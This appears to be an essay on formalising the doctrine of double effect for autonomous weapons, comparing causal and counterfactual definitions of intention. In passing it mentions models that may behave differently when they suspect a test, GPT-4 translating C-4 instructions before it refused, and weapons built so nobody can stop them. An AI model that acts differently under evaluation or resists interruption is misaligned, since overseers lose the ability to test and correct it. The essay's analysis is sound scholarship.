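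Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will kill just as many civilians. According to the doctrine, the terror raid is wrong and the tactical raid may be permissible, though the lack of intent to kill civilians is not enough to make it so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, customary law also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions and to warn civilians where circumstances allow, which the standard example omits.

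Arkin's governor had a list of prohibitions and a rough table for proportionality, but nothing for telling a means from a side effect.

### Three plans for stopping a rocket launcher

Suppose the crew of a rocket launcher are about to fire on a village, where the rocket will kill five people. An autonomous weapon has found the launcher and has three options:

- Plan A: destroy the launcher. The blast also kills two passers-by.
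- Plan B: kill two farmers in the next field. The crew know them, run over to help, and miss their chance to fire.
- Plan C: wait. The five villagers die.

If all of this is certain and *D* is the number of deaths, then *D*(A) = *D*(B) = 2 and *D*(C) = 5. A rule that minimises deaths rules out waiting (C) and ranks A and B equally, although most people would find B far worse than A.

To distinguish them, we can ask whether each plan would still work if the civilians survived. Plan A would, because the missile wrecks the launcher whether or not the passers-by live, so their deaths are a side effect. Plan B would fail because the crew would stay at their posts and fire, so in that plan the deaths are a means.

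The answer depends on what else one imagines changing. Jonathan Bennett made this point about the two bombers in a 1981 lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, and the same three readings apply here. If the civilians' survival is the only change, and the crew leave anyway for no reason, both plans work. If one also changes the earlier events that would have led to the deaths, both fail, because the blast that wrecks the launcher is certain to kill the passers-by, so if they are alive there was no blast. The plans have different outcomes only if one changes what follows from the deaths and keeps earlier events the same.

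Software can use a causal model to distinguish a harm used as a means from one that is a side effect, at least if someone has given it the right model. A causal model represents a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. To test a "what if", the program sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates the variables that depend on it, and leaves the variables that influence it unchanged.

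### Deleting the victims

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) turned the doctrine into conditions that a theorem prover can check. They describe a situation in logical formulas and give each effect a numerical value. An action complies if it is not forbidden, its net value exceeds a positive threshold, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. They also wanted to require that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but left this out because it is hard to compute.

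Under their definition, the program tests whether the farmers' deaths are a means by deleting every formula that mentions the farmers and checking whether the good effect still follows. In plan B it doesn't, because nothing draws the crew away. In plan A, the missile still destroys the launcher after the program deletes the formulas that mention the passers-by.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing somebody in front of it. Each death had a value of −1 and the threshold was 0.5. The prover approved the switch and rejected the push. Fewer than 40 formulas described each scenario, and each stage of the computation took about a second or less.

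The condition about intention made no difference to these results. The researchers specified an obligation to save the two people, and the prover derived the agent's intention from that obligation, so even the agent who pushes somebody to his death intended nothing bad. Only the deletion test distinguished the two cases. It tests causal structure, and a program can run it without anyone having to settle whether a machine has intentions of its own.

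### Guaranteeing the outcome

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) ask whether the attacker would still have a reason to attack if the farmers were going to die anyway. Their definition therefore holds the deaths fixed instead of removing them.

Let *U*(*a*) be the expected value of action *a* to the agent. Let *U*(*b*; *X* as in *a*) be the value of an alternative *b* if some outside force fixed the outcomes *X* at whatever *a* would have made them. An agent who does *a* intends to affect the outcomes in *X* if, for some alternative *b*,

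*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*b*; *X* as in *a*),

and if no smaller part of *X* satisfies the inequality. In other words, once *X* is settled, the agent has no further reason to prefer *a*. The restriction to the smallest such set keeps out effects that make no difference to the choice.

In the launcher example, let the value of an outcome be minus the number of deaths, and let the alternative to each plan be waiting. Plans A and B both have a value of −2. If the passers-by in plan A died anyway and the weapon waited, seven people would be dead, for a value of −7. Firing would still improve the outcome, so the passers-by's deaths are not intended in plan A. If the farmers in plan B died anyway and the weapon waited, the crew would run to them, the villagers would live, and the value would again be −2. Firing would gain nothing, so the farmers' deaths are intended in plan B.

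| Plan | Deaths | The five villagers, if the two civilians survived | Total deaths from waiting, if the two civilians died anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | live | 7 |
| B | 2 | die | 2 |
| C | 5 | not applicable | not applicable |

The same paper's separate measure of blameworthiness does not distinguish A from B. It starts with how much an action raises the probability of an outcome compared with an alternative, and lowers that figure if the alternative would have burdened the agent, for instance with effort or danger. Compared with waiting, both plans raise the probability of the two civilian deaths from 0 to 1. If waiting places no such burden on the attacker, the degree of blameworthiness is 1 in both cases.

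Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the program considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave this "reference set" to the modeller, but suggest including the default of doing nothing, and sometimes the option that society regards as moral. Here, plan A is arguably the moral alternative to B. But A is exactly as good as B on a count of deaths, so if A is in the set, the inequality holds before anything is fixed. Taken literally, the definition then implies that a weapon carrying out plan B does not intend to affect anything. Engineers who knew of this problem could avoid it by comparing B only with waiting.

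Computing time is less of a problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that working out what an agent intends is, in general, harder than solving NP-complete problems. But it becomes manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent, which is presumably true of most weapons.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the basic idea and fixes some of the details. Under its informal definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

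The repair changes how the definition identifies the result an agent intends, once it is clear which variable the agent is trying to affect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner pick the best result that the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues imagine an app that tries to maximise viewing time. Its best result might be that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the app cannot influence. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the app intends this result and does not intend ordinary viewing. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only what it believes its decision will cause.

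No definition has become standard since. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls consensus on a formal definition an open problem, and notes that a well-known textbook called the search for one "the road to hell". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the definition by Ward and colleagues.

### The closeness problem

Bennett applied the counterfactual test strictly and got results that he himself found absurd. The terror bomber needs the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that the civilians are dead. His plan requires only that their bodies be "inoperative" for that long, and it would work equally well if they came back to life after the surrender. The bomber knows that they won't, but according to the test he intends only the temporary condition and merely foresees that it will be permanent.

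Plan B has the same gap. The crew will leave their posts if the farmers fall down and lie still for ten minutes, so the plan would still work if the farmers were only stunned. If that is the test, their deaths count as a side effect of knocking them down with a missile.

Bennett considered several repairs to the doctrine. Parthemore and Whitby record in *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics* that Philippa Foot wrote in 1967 that some pairs of events are "much too close" for the doctrine to apply. Bennett objected that nobody had explained what closeness is or why it should matter morally. Charles Fried argued that to put a bullet through a man just *is* to harm him. But even if two descriptions pick out the same act, a person can intend it under one and not the other. A man may intend to pull a trigger, and thereby kill his wife, without intending to kill her.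 Gilbert Harman suggested that someone who has never thought of "disabled but not dead" as a possibility can't intend to disable people without intending to kill them. This helps with unreflective bombers, but Bennett pointed out that the problem returns if a bomber considers the possibility, even as a fantasy.

In a causal model, closeness becomes a question of which variables to include. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley will still kill five people unless it hits a man on the loop and stops. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has only a variable for his death, the agent intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is appropriate for an agent who can't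 imagine the man surviving.

The same thing happens with plan B. Suppose a programmer adds a variable for whether the farmers fall, and makes both their deaths and the crew's departure depend on it. Changing the deaths variable alone then no longer affects whether the crew leaves, so the deaths count as unintended, even though nothing about the missile or the farmers has changed. This is awkward for a safety test, because a weapon with a more detailed model of the world would pass more easily. Engineers could forbid the extra variable, but then they would be deciding the moral question themselves, and the test result would only reflect their decision.

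A better response may be to stop asking about death in particular. Warren Quinn proposed in 1989 that the important distinction is between direct and indirect agency. In harmful direct agency, people come to harm at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further a purpose through their involvement. Plan B depends on the farmers' involvement whether the crew respond to their deaths or only to their falling, so it counts as direct either way. Quinn's idea is related to Kant's ban on using people merely as means, but he did not treat direct harm as absolutely forbidden. He held that it needs a stronger justification than the same harm caused indirectly.

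Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test comes fairly close to this, because it removes the people and not just their deaths. Without the farmers, nobody falls over and the crew stay put, however many variables the model contains. But the test can misclassify deaths. Suppose the missile can find the launcher at night only because passers-by have left their headlights shining on it. Deleting the passers-by also deletes the headlights, so the missile misses. The test would class their deaths as a means, although only the light was useful. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and note that it becomes unintuitive when two effects involve the same object.

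A weapon using Quinn's distinction would also need a definition of whom the distinction protects. The laws of war allow shooting an enemy soldier to stop an attack, even though this involves the soldier in the way Quinn describes.

### Dependence on the description

Other choices of variable can cause the opposite error, classing a side effect as intended. Suppose the weapon in plan A could destroy the launcher with a larger bomb that would kill four passers-by, but picks the smaller missile to keep the deaths down to two. If its model has a single variable for the number of civilian deaths, and that number were fixed at two regardless of the weapon's choice, the larger bomb would be just as good as the smaller missile. By the definition of Ward and colleagues, the weapon therefore intentionally causes two deaths, and it would fail a rule against intending any bad effect because it had tried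 to limit the harm. A separate variable for each passer-by gives a more sensible result, in which the weapon intends that two of them survive and the deaths of the other two are a side effect.

So someone still has to judge how to describe a plan, but under these definitions they do it when writing the model. That is an improvement in some respects, because reviewers can read a list of variables, argue about it, and test it on known cases before anyone deploys the weapon. They can't do this with a commander's private description of a raid.

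Logicians face a similar difficulty. In a standard logic of belief or knowledge, an agent who believes something also believes everything that follows from it. If intention worked this way, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled, knowing that it will hurt, would also intend the pain, and the doctrine's distinction between intended and foreseen harm would disappear. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue in *Hyperintensional Intention* that a logic of intention should let an agent intend one thing without intending another, even if the agent knows the two are equivalent. In one example, a citizen pays taxes to stay out of trouble, knowing that the monarch spends all tax money on ceremonies. The citizen's taxes are paid if and only if they are spent on ceremonies, but the citizen need not intend to fund ceremonies.

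This covers the tactical bomber in the extreme case where the factory falls if and only if the civilians die. Khaitovich and Özgün's solution ties intention to the agent's *decision problem*, the question the agent is trying to answer about what to do. An agent can intend only what bears on that question. This is quite natural for a person, but somebody has to write a weapon's decision problem. If it mentions only launchers and crews, a logic of this kind could not attribute to the weapon an intention to kill the farmers, even in plan B.

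Training a model on people's verdicts would not be a neutral way to choose the description either. Joshua Knobe's psychological research indicates that people are more likely to call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many would say that this person intended the workman's death but that someone who diverted the trolley to save five people did not, although the death is no more useful in one case than in the other. A classifier trained on such labels might learn which killings people approve of. If the weapon then used its output to decide which killings are permissible, the reasoning would be circular.

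### Policies without a plan

Everything so far assumes that the system has a plan to inspect, and some systems do. A classical planning program stores a goal and a list of steps, each with its preconditions and effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch how to find the means by checking which effects serve as preconditions for later steps. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions in a simulator and receives numerical rewards, maps sensor readings to actions and may contain no such plan. If the reward is the number of villagers who survive, training might produce something like plan B simply because firing into the next field tended to be followed by a high score.

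Such a policy may act with intent even though it does not plan. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which a person intends a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition does not require a plan. The paper suggests that a reward could stand in for the desire, and that the effect of training on the choice of action could stand in for the belief, though it concedes that this may be "stretching belief too far".

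Govindarajulu and Bringsjord are less hopeful about black boxes, systems whose internal workings nobody can inspect. Two self-driving cars might both hit a dog to avoid a person, though one has learned to like killing dogs. Both cars had the same options and took the same action, so someone who saw only this event couldn't tell which car complies with the doctrine. They conclude that such systems are impossible to verify, and that a system must at least disclose its intentions and prohibitions. Asking it to state its intentions would not be enough, because people would have to trust its answer.

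Ward and colleagues offer a partial way round this. Testers can learn little from one event, but they can change the circumstances and watch what the system does. If its behaviour changes when they guarantee an outcome, that is evidence that it was acting to bring the outcome about. Ward and colleagues applied this test to software agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin, normally at the far end of the level. One agent's designers had trained it to collect coins, but when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level. The coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with the coin in many different places, changed course, which suggests that it was trying to reach the coin.

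A tester could treat the weapon in the same way. In one simulated run, the farmers are already dead and the crew have already gone to them. If the weapon would otherwise have attacked the farmers but holds its fire in this run, their deaths were probably a means. In a run based on plan A, the weapon should still attack the launcher when the passers-by are already dead. The tester would need to run many variations, because a change in behaviour can have several causes.

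The test's results can be hard to interpret, as the experiments with the language model GPT-4 show. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. GPT-4 may not have recognised the text as instructions for C-4 until the user named it, in which case the test is wrong about its intention. Or it may have recognised the text from the start, and the added sentence shifted its priority from being helpful to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach him. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. A weapon's policy might likewise respond to bodies in a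 field as a sign that a battle is under way. Ward and colleagues' proof that behaviour reveals intention assumes a system that responds optimally to every change in its environment, and no trained policy does so in every case. The test also won't work on a system that behaves differently when it suspects a test, as some of the models in the UK AISI investigation may have done.

Examining the designers' purposes does not help much here. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* assesses intent at the level of design, and treats an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. This test would cover a manufacturer who set out to build a terror weapon, but not a policy that had arrived at plan B by itself, because nobody designed the policy to kill farmers.

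### Whether intention bears on permissibility

Some philosophers think this effort is unnecessary because intention has no bearing on whether an act is permissible. McMahan (2009) wrote in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that the doctrine of double effect had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. He defends the doctrine and sets out its critics' arguments in some detail.

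The critics prefer a version of the case in which both bombers destroy the same military facility and, in doing so, kill the children in the hospital next door. The tactical bomber aims to destroy the facility, while the terror bomber aims to kill the children and bombs the facility because that makes a big enough explosion. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines one of these pilots asking whether he may drop his bombs. She thinks it would be very odd to reply that it depends on his intentions and that he should look inward to find out what they are. For Thomson, the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world, such as the military gain and the number of children killed, which are the same for both pilots.

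McMahan replies that defenders of the doctrine never meant pilots to examine their own intentions in this way. A conscientious pilot normally decides whether the raid is permissible before he forms a settled intention. But a pilot who already intends to spread terror can ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and McMahan thinks he may not.

T. M. Scanlon objects that permissibility concerns the options an agent can choose between, and nobody can choose what to see as a reason. In Scanlon's example, a woman saves a man she hates, but only because his death would enrich her political opponent. She surely may save him. McMahan agrees, but says the doctrine forbids acting for *wrongful* reasons and does not require admirable ones, and wanting to limit an opponent's funds is not wrongful. McMahan also thinks the point about choice would make too much permissible. A person might be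 able to save a stranger easily, but have nothing to gain by it and not see the stranger's need as a reason. If he can't choose to see it as one, he can't choose to save the stranger, and on Scanlon's view he would seem to do nothing wrong by not saving him.

Thomson also appeals to the trolley on the loop. She argues that if it is permissible to divert a trolley onto one person to save five in the ordinary case, an extra bit of track behind him can hardly make it wrong, even though his body is now needed to stop the trolley. McMahan does not share this intuition. He supposes that the agent, after throwing the switch, finds that she could still free the man. In the ordinary case she would obviously be obliged to do so, but on the loop she would have to leave him there, because the five will die unless the trolley hits him. Leaving him there looks much more like pushing him onto the track.

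McMahan's replies show that the doctrine is still defensible, but the argument about choice doesn't seem to refute Scanlon. It relies on the intuition that the indifferent bystander acts wrongly, and Scanlon could explain the wrongness by the stranger's need, which is a fact about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon holds that an agent's intention can reveal what is wrong with his reasoning without making an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Bennett similarly held that people use morality to decide what they may do, and consider intention later, when they judge one another for what they have done.

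If these critics are right, a design specification need not mention intention, but plan B would still be unacceptable. The rule of distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians, and the missile in plan B is aimed at two farmers. A weapon that can attack only launchers cannot carry out plan B, so in this case a restriction on targets can replace a test for means, and it is far easier to specify.

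The restriction would allow a weapon to choose one launcher over another on the grounds that it stood beside a crowded market, where panic would draw troops away. Walzer's requirement would forbid this if the other launcher was equally useful and had fewer people near it. Both rules refer only to facts about the attack and its alternatives. Intention makes a difference of its own only when an ill-motivated attacker chooses the same attack that a well-motivated one would have chosen.

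McMahan discusses such a case, in which a commander has to choose a pilot for a justified raid on the facility beside the hospital. One pilot has the right motive but is likely to miss, and the other is highly accurate but wants to kill the children. McMahan believes the accurate pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may send him, because commanders are responsible mainly for what their subordinates do and much less for why they do it. If that is correct, even someone who accepts double effect could allow a commander to launch a weapon that fails a test for intention, provided its attack would be the same in every respect.

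Bennett points out that if a civilian survives the raid, the tactical bomber has no further interest in him, while the terror bomber has a reason to drop another bomb. Bennett set this difference aside because the doctrine is supposed to apply even when the deaths are certain. In practice a commander can seldom be certain of them, so the difference is useful for testing a weapon. Testers can have the simulator destroy the facility, leave the hospital standing, and see whether the weapon attacks again.

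## Acting for a reason, and whether the constraints bind a machine

A weapon that left the hospital alone after destroying the facility would do what a well-motivated pilot does, but it may hold back only because no targets remain on its list, whereas the pilot holds back because the children are innocent. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes acting according to ethical principles from acting from them. A soldier who spares a prisoner because an officer is watching acts according to the rule, while one who spares him because he is helpless acts from it. An onlooker might see a difference between the two soldiers only after the officer leaves.

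### The right-reasons argument

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) wanted to explain why so many people recoil from autonomous weapons. Besides their argument from codifiability, they gave one that would apply even to a weapon that always chose the right target. They argued that whoever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot, because it does not act for reasons at all. They concluded that there is something wrong with deploying such a weapon, however well it performs.

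The first premise extends an idea from just war theory, the traditional body of thought about when and how to fight, which requires a state to go to war with the right intention. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the theory has not traditionally required this of a soldier's every act. Purves and colleagues think it should, and cite the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Peter Asaro in support.

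Purves and colleagues also appeal to two imagined soldiers, both fighting for a country that is defending itself. Racist Soldier kills only legitimate targets, but out of hatred for the enemy. Sociopathic Soldier never treats the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason not to do it, though he is not a sadist. He respects distinction and proportionality, follows orders well, and kills scores of enemy soldiers. Purves and colleagues expect readers to find it troubling to send either man to war, and they think an autonomous weapon is like Sociopathic Soldier.

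Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh this objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept the awkward consequence that the objection applies to a landmine that could recognise and spare civilians but not to an ordinary landmine, because only the first would be choosing whom to kill.

### Soldiers who kill from hatred or by drill

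Real soldiers often fail to meet the standard set by the first premise. The philosopher Patrick Lin told a UN meeting in 2015 that very few soldiers think about the moral worth of their adversaries when they pull a trigger. In Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, which is based on that testimony, Lin adds that soldiers at most consider whether the target is legal, and that some act from open racism. If killing were permissible only when done for the right reasons, much of the killing in just wars would be impermissible, even if every target were lawful.

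Purves and colleagues reply that armies regret having sociopaths in their ranks and cannot always screen them out. Foreseeing that a few will enlist is different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them. That seems fair, but it shifts the question from the soldier's act to the army's choice of whom to send. In McMahan's case, a commander may send an accurate pilot who has bad motives, so the choice can be permissible even if the act is not. Someone who agrees with McMahan can accept the first premise as a rule for soldiers and still deny that it prohibits a commander from launching a machine.

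The unease about the two soldiers also has a simpler explanation. In real life, a man who hates the enemy is quite likely to shoot prisoners when nobody is looking. The example stipulates that he won't, but readers may not fully account for this when they react. To the extent that their unease is about risk, it doesn't carry over to a weapon with a good record in realistic trials.

The objection can be outweighed, so how actual soldiers behave also matters. Arkin bases much of his case for robots on a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's office published during the Iraq war. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes the number of war crimes that troops admitted to, or had seen and not reported, as "staggering". Because these are failures of conduct, they don't refute the premise about reasons, but they do make it easier for a weapon to be better than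 a soldier on balance.

Killing by drill is a weaker counterexample than killing from hatred. A trained soldier may fire at a muzzle flash before thinking and still act for a reason, just as drivers brake for reasons without attending to each press of the pedal. The soldier's habit came from training that he accepted for a purpose, and he would stop firing if he saw that the flash was a child's torch. His shot is connected to a reason largely by a pattern in what he would do if things were different. This supports Purves and colleagues' first premise but weakens their second, because a machine could have such a pattern too.

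Other critics think the argument would also rule out machines that most people welcome. Dombrovszki notes that driverless cars, too, make decisions about life and death when a crash is unavoidable and the car has to hit something. A defender could restrict the premise to deliberate killing, which is the purpose of a weapon but not of a car, though they would have to justify this restriction.

In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) imagines two nations that settle a dispute by sending only machines into a zone without people. Nobody dies, and both nations abide by the result. Madock thinks this war must be permissible, but that the right-reasons argument would forbid it because the machines still don't act for reasons. But the argument's first premise, as Purves and colleagues state it, concerns matters of life and death, and this war involves none. The case does show that the argument can only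 be an objection to autonomous weapons killing people, not to the weapons as such.

### Tool or agent

Lin's more basic objection is that it is a category mistake to demand that a weapon act for the right reasons. Nobody requires a bullet or a guided missile to be respectful before it strikes, or expects moral reflection from a military dog. They lack the capacity, so it makes little sense to fault them for not using it. Lin suggests that if killing does require moral reflection, that reflection could take place in the design of the weapons and among the leaders who authorise their use.

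Purves and colleagues would say that a bullet, unlike an autonomous weapon, does not pick its victim. Their argument works only if the weapon is enough of an agent to be the one that decides, but not enough of one to have reasons. It is doubtful that anything fits this description. The person who launches the weapon does the killing if the weapon is a tool, and may have good reasons for it, while if the weapon is an agent, it is not obvious that it has no reasons. Sparrow makes a related argument about respect for the enemy, and acknowledges that its strongest form works only if the robot itself can be treated as doing the killing.

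The middle position has some merit. A commander who launches a weapon over a valley for six hours has a reason to attack enemy troops there, but neither the commander nor anyone else has a reason that concerns the particular man it eventually kills. However, the same is true of a gunner who shells a wood where enemy soldiers are hiding, which weakens the argument. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine is morally different from being killed by a human combatant.

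Current weapons are better described as tools. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that such machines inherit their goals from people, and can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, is more willing to call robots agents, but only when their behaviour cannot be explained without attributing to them a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. A Harpy does not meet this condition, because its signal library explains every dive.

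### If constraints do not apply to machines

Two of the three philosophers behind the right-reasons argument later drew a very different conclusion from the same premise, that robots are not moral agents. According to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves conclude in "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017) that robot ethics should be consequentialist, judging what a robot does only by the outcome.

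The inference has some force. Deontological constraints apply to agents, and an avalanche is not an agent. If someone asks which way an avalanche "should" go, the only sensible answer is whichever way does the least damage. On this view, a machine that kills one person to save five breaks no rule, because the rules don't apply to it. In the rocket-launcher example, suppose the weapon cannot reach the launcher, so plan A is unavailable. A weapon that minimised deaths would then kill the two farmers to draw the crew away, and on this view it would have done nothing wrong.

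Talbot, Jenkins and Purves also argued from probability. Francis and Karhu (2023) report the argument in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*. It may be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, yet permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent risk of death on someone for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing a billion headaches. If so, the constraint against harming weakens faster than the probability of harm falls, while the reason to help weakens only in proportion to the probability of helping. A programmer who thinks rights and good outcomes will very rarely conflict could then let the machine ignore rights when they do.

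Francis and Karhu doubt that reasons against harming differ in this way from reasons to help. They also point out that the argument depends on considering machines one at a time. If each of 100,000 cars has a 0.01 per cent chance of facing the conflict, the probability that none will is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.0045 per cent. The manufacturer can therefore be practically certain that some car will face it. An army that buys drones in the same numbers would be in the same position.

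### The Reduction to Acts Thesis

Francis and Karhu also think a machine may sometimes do what a person may not, but for different reasons. They argue against the *Reduction to Acts Thesis*, which holds that programming a machine to do something in a given situation is permissible if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there. If the thesis were true, engineers could find out how to program a weapon by asking what a soldier ought to do in its place.

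Francis and Karhu reject the natural argument for the thesis, which is that a machine ought to do whatever a person ought to do when facing the same choice. They say a machine has no obligations. One can say that a toaster ought to toast bread, but in that sense a weapon "ought" to fire whenever it receives a properly authorised command, even at an innocent civilian. A programmer gives the machine a disposition, and the ethics of creating a disposition can differ from the ethics of the acts it leads to.

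One difference is that other people can know about the disposition in advance. Francis and Karhu imagine a police force whose robots respond to any hostage-taking by killing everyone present, hostages included. If would-be kidnappers know this, they will probably take no hostages. It may be permissible to program the robots this way, although it would be wrong for an officer to order such an attack on an actual hostage scene. The same reasoning applies to a doomsday device that destroys the world after a nuclear attack. Programming it could be permissible if rival states were certain to act rationally and there were no chance of a mishap.

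A military counterpart would be a weapon publicly programmed to strike rocket launchers no matter how many civilians the enemy had placed around them. For the argument to hold, the enemy would have to know about the program, believe the weapon would follow it and care about the consequences, and the weapon would have to be unlikely to mistake other vehicles for launchers. These conditions look hard to meet. If the deterrent failed, the weapon would carry out a massacre that no one could have justified ordering.

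The second argument starts from the programmer's ignorance about who will gain and who will lose. In a case Francis and Karhu call Medical Robot, three unconscious patients have the same disease. It will develop into one of three equally likely stages, and the stage will be the same for all three patients. At each stage, the disease kills the two patients whose blood type does not match the stage. A drug reverses this, so that the disease kills only the patient whose blood type matches.

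| Stage of the disease | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca (type B), Annabelle (type AB) | Ali (type A) |
| B | Ali, Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali, Bianca | Annabelle |

Once the stage is known, giving the drug means killing an identified patient who would have lived, in order to save two others. Most people think that is wrong. Before anyone knows the stage, the drug lowers each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, so everybody has reason to want it. Francis and Karhu conclude that someone may irrevocably program a robot beforehand to give the drug once the stage is known, even though a doctor would not be allowed to give it then.

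A critic can object that the programmer already knows that the robot will kill one person to save two, and that learning the person's name adds nothing. The critic might appeal to the principle that someone who would rank two options the same way whatever the missing facts turned out to be should rank them that way now. Francis and Karhu reply with a variant in which each patient has a separate drug that affects nobody else. Giving Ali his drug halves his risk, like a dangerous operation for a deadlier cancer, and withholding it would be absurd. The same is true for Bianca and Annabelle. But giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the single drug.

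This argument seems good, but it supports less than the slogan about "dirty work" suggests. Suppose the five villagers and two farmers belong to one community, and nobody yet knows which two will be out in the field. Each of the seven has a 5/7 chance of dying if the weapon waits, and a 2/7 chance if its program includes plan B. All seven would therefore be safer with plan B, which kills the farmers. Yet plan B would use the farmers' deaths to move the crew, whereas in Medical Robot the others would recover just as well if the patient who dies survived.

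Francis and Karhu accept that this sort of difference can matter. In an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, a machine selects ten of a hundred paralysed children by lottery and kills them in medical experiments that cure the other ninety. Francis and Karhu allow that starting the machine may be wrong even if the gamble is in every child's interest, because killing children to use their bodies is especially wrong. They claim only that an act has *some* justification if it is in everyone's interest beforehand. So their argument is a much stronger challenge to the constraint against killing a few to save more than to the constraint against using people.

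It also applies less often in war than in medicine, where the patients who run the risk are the ones who benefit. An army usually programs its weapons to protect its own troops and towns, while the civilians near the target belong to the other side and gain little or nothing from the policy.

### Programmers and commanders remain bound

Someone who sets a trap that kills a visitor cannot excuse the death by saying that the trap is not a moral agent, because the constraint against killing applies to the person who set it. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves seem to agree. According to the review, they do not think their conclusion makes it permissible for humans, who are moral agents, to create consequentialist robots. The argument therefore justifies much less about weapons than it seemed to. The engineer who wrote plan B into the machine may have done wrong even if the machine does no wrong by killing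 the farmers.

Frick would apply a stricter rule, the Decomposition Test, under which a multi-stage procedure is permissible only if what happens at every stage is justifiable to each person at that time. A programmed machine counts as a stand-in for a human agent. The robot in Medical Robot fails the test because, by the time it acts, the patient it kills has become identifiable. Francis and Karhu object that one can ask whether it was right to program and deploy the machine, but once nobody can interfere with it, no human act is left to justify.

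They test this with a variation on the experiment in which a button kills ten of the hundred children at random. Doctors then study the bodies, and none of the children had objected to this. No step sacrifices an identified child for the others, yet the procedure seems no better than the original. So Frick's test does not explain what is wrong in either case. Francis and Karhu have the stronger argument here, but their view does not give commanders more freedom to kill, because they also hold that killing with a drone is no easier to justify than killing with one's bare hands.

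The commander usually knows more than the programmer did. A programmer may write a rule years before a war and have no idea whom it will harm. A commander who launches the weapon over a valley may know who lives in the village and who works in the field. The ignorance that justified the rule is then gone, and the commander is more like a doctor who knows the stage of the disease. Writing a program could therefore be permissible even if launching the weapon that runs it would be wrong.

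Being able to recall the weapon makes this worse. If it was right to program the robot to give the drug, but would be wrong to give it by hand, it seems that one should program the robot and then stop it. Francis and Karhu respond mainly by restricting their claim to machines that nobody can stop. They also suggest that the program may be like a fair lottery, whose result people should honour even if they would have shared things out differently without one. The restricted claim doesn't cover most autonomous weapons in service, which have a supervisor who can cancel an attack. It would cover the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia, which had no antennas. Francis and Karhu note that the reasons for a program are also reasons to prevent later interference with it. This is worrying for a weapon, because the supervisor who might interfere is also the person who could correct its mistakes.

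### Control by morality

MacIntosh thinks the debate places too much weight on who is in control. Many critics want "meaningful human control" over every lethal decision. *Fire and Forget* (MacIntosh 2021) instead proposes "meaningful moral control", which requires only that the right thing happen. People would choose a good robot that would kill only someone deserving over a bad human who would kill someone undeserving. Commanders already delegate such decisions to soldiers who apply their own criteria, so a commander often cannot predict who will die.

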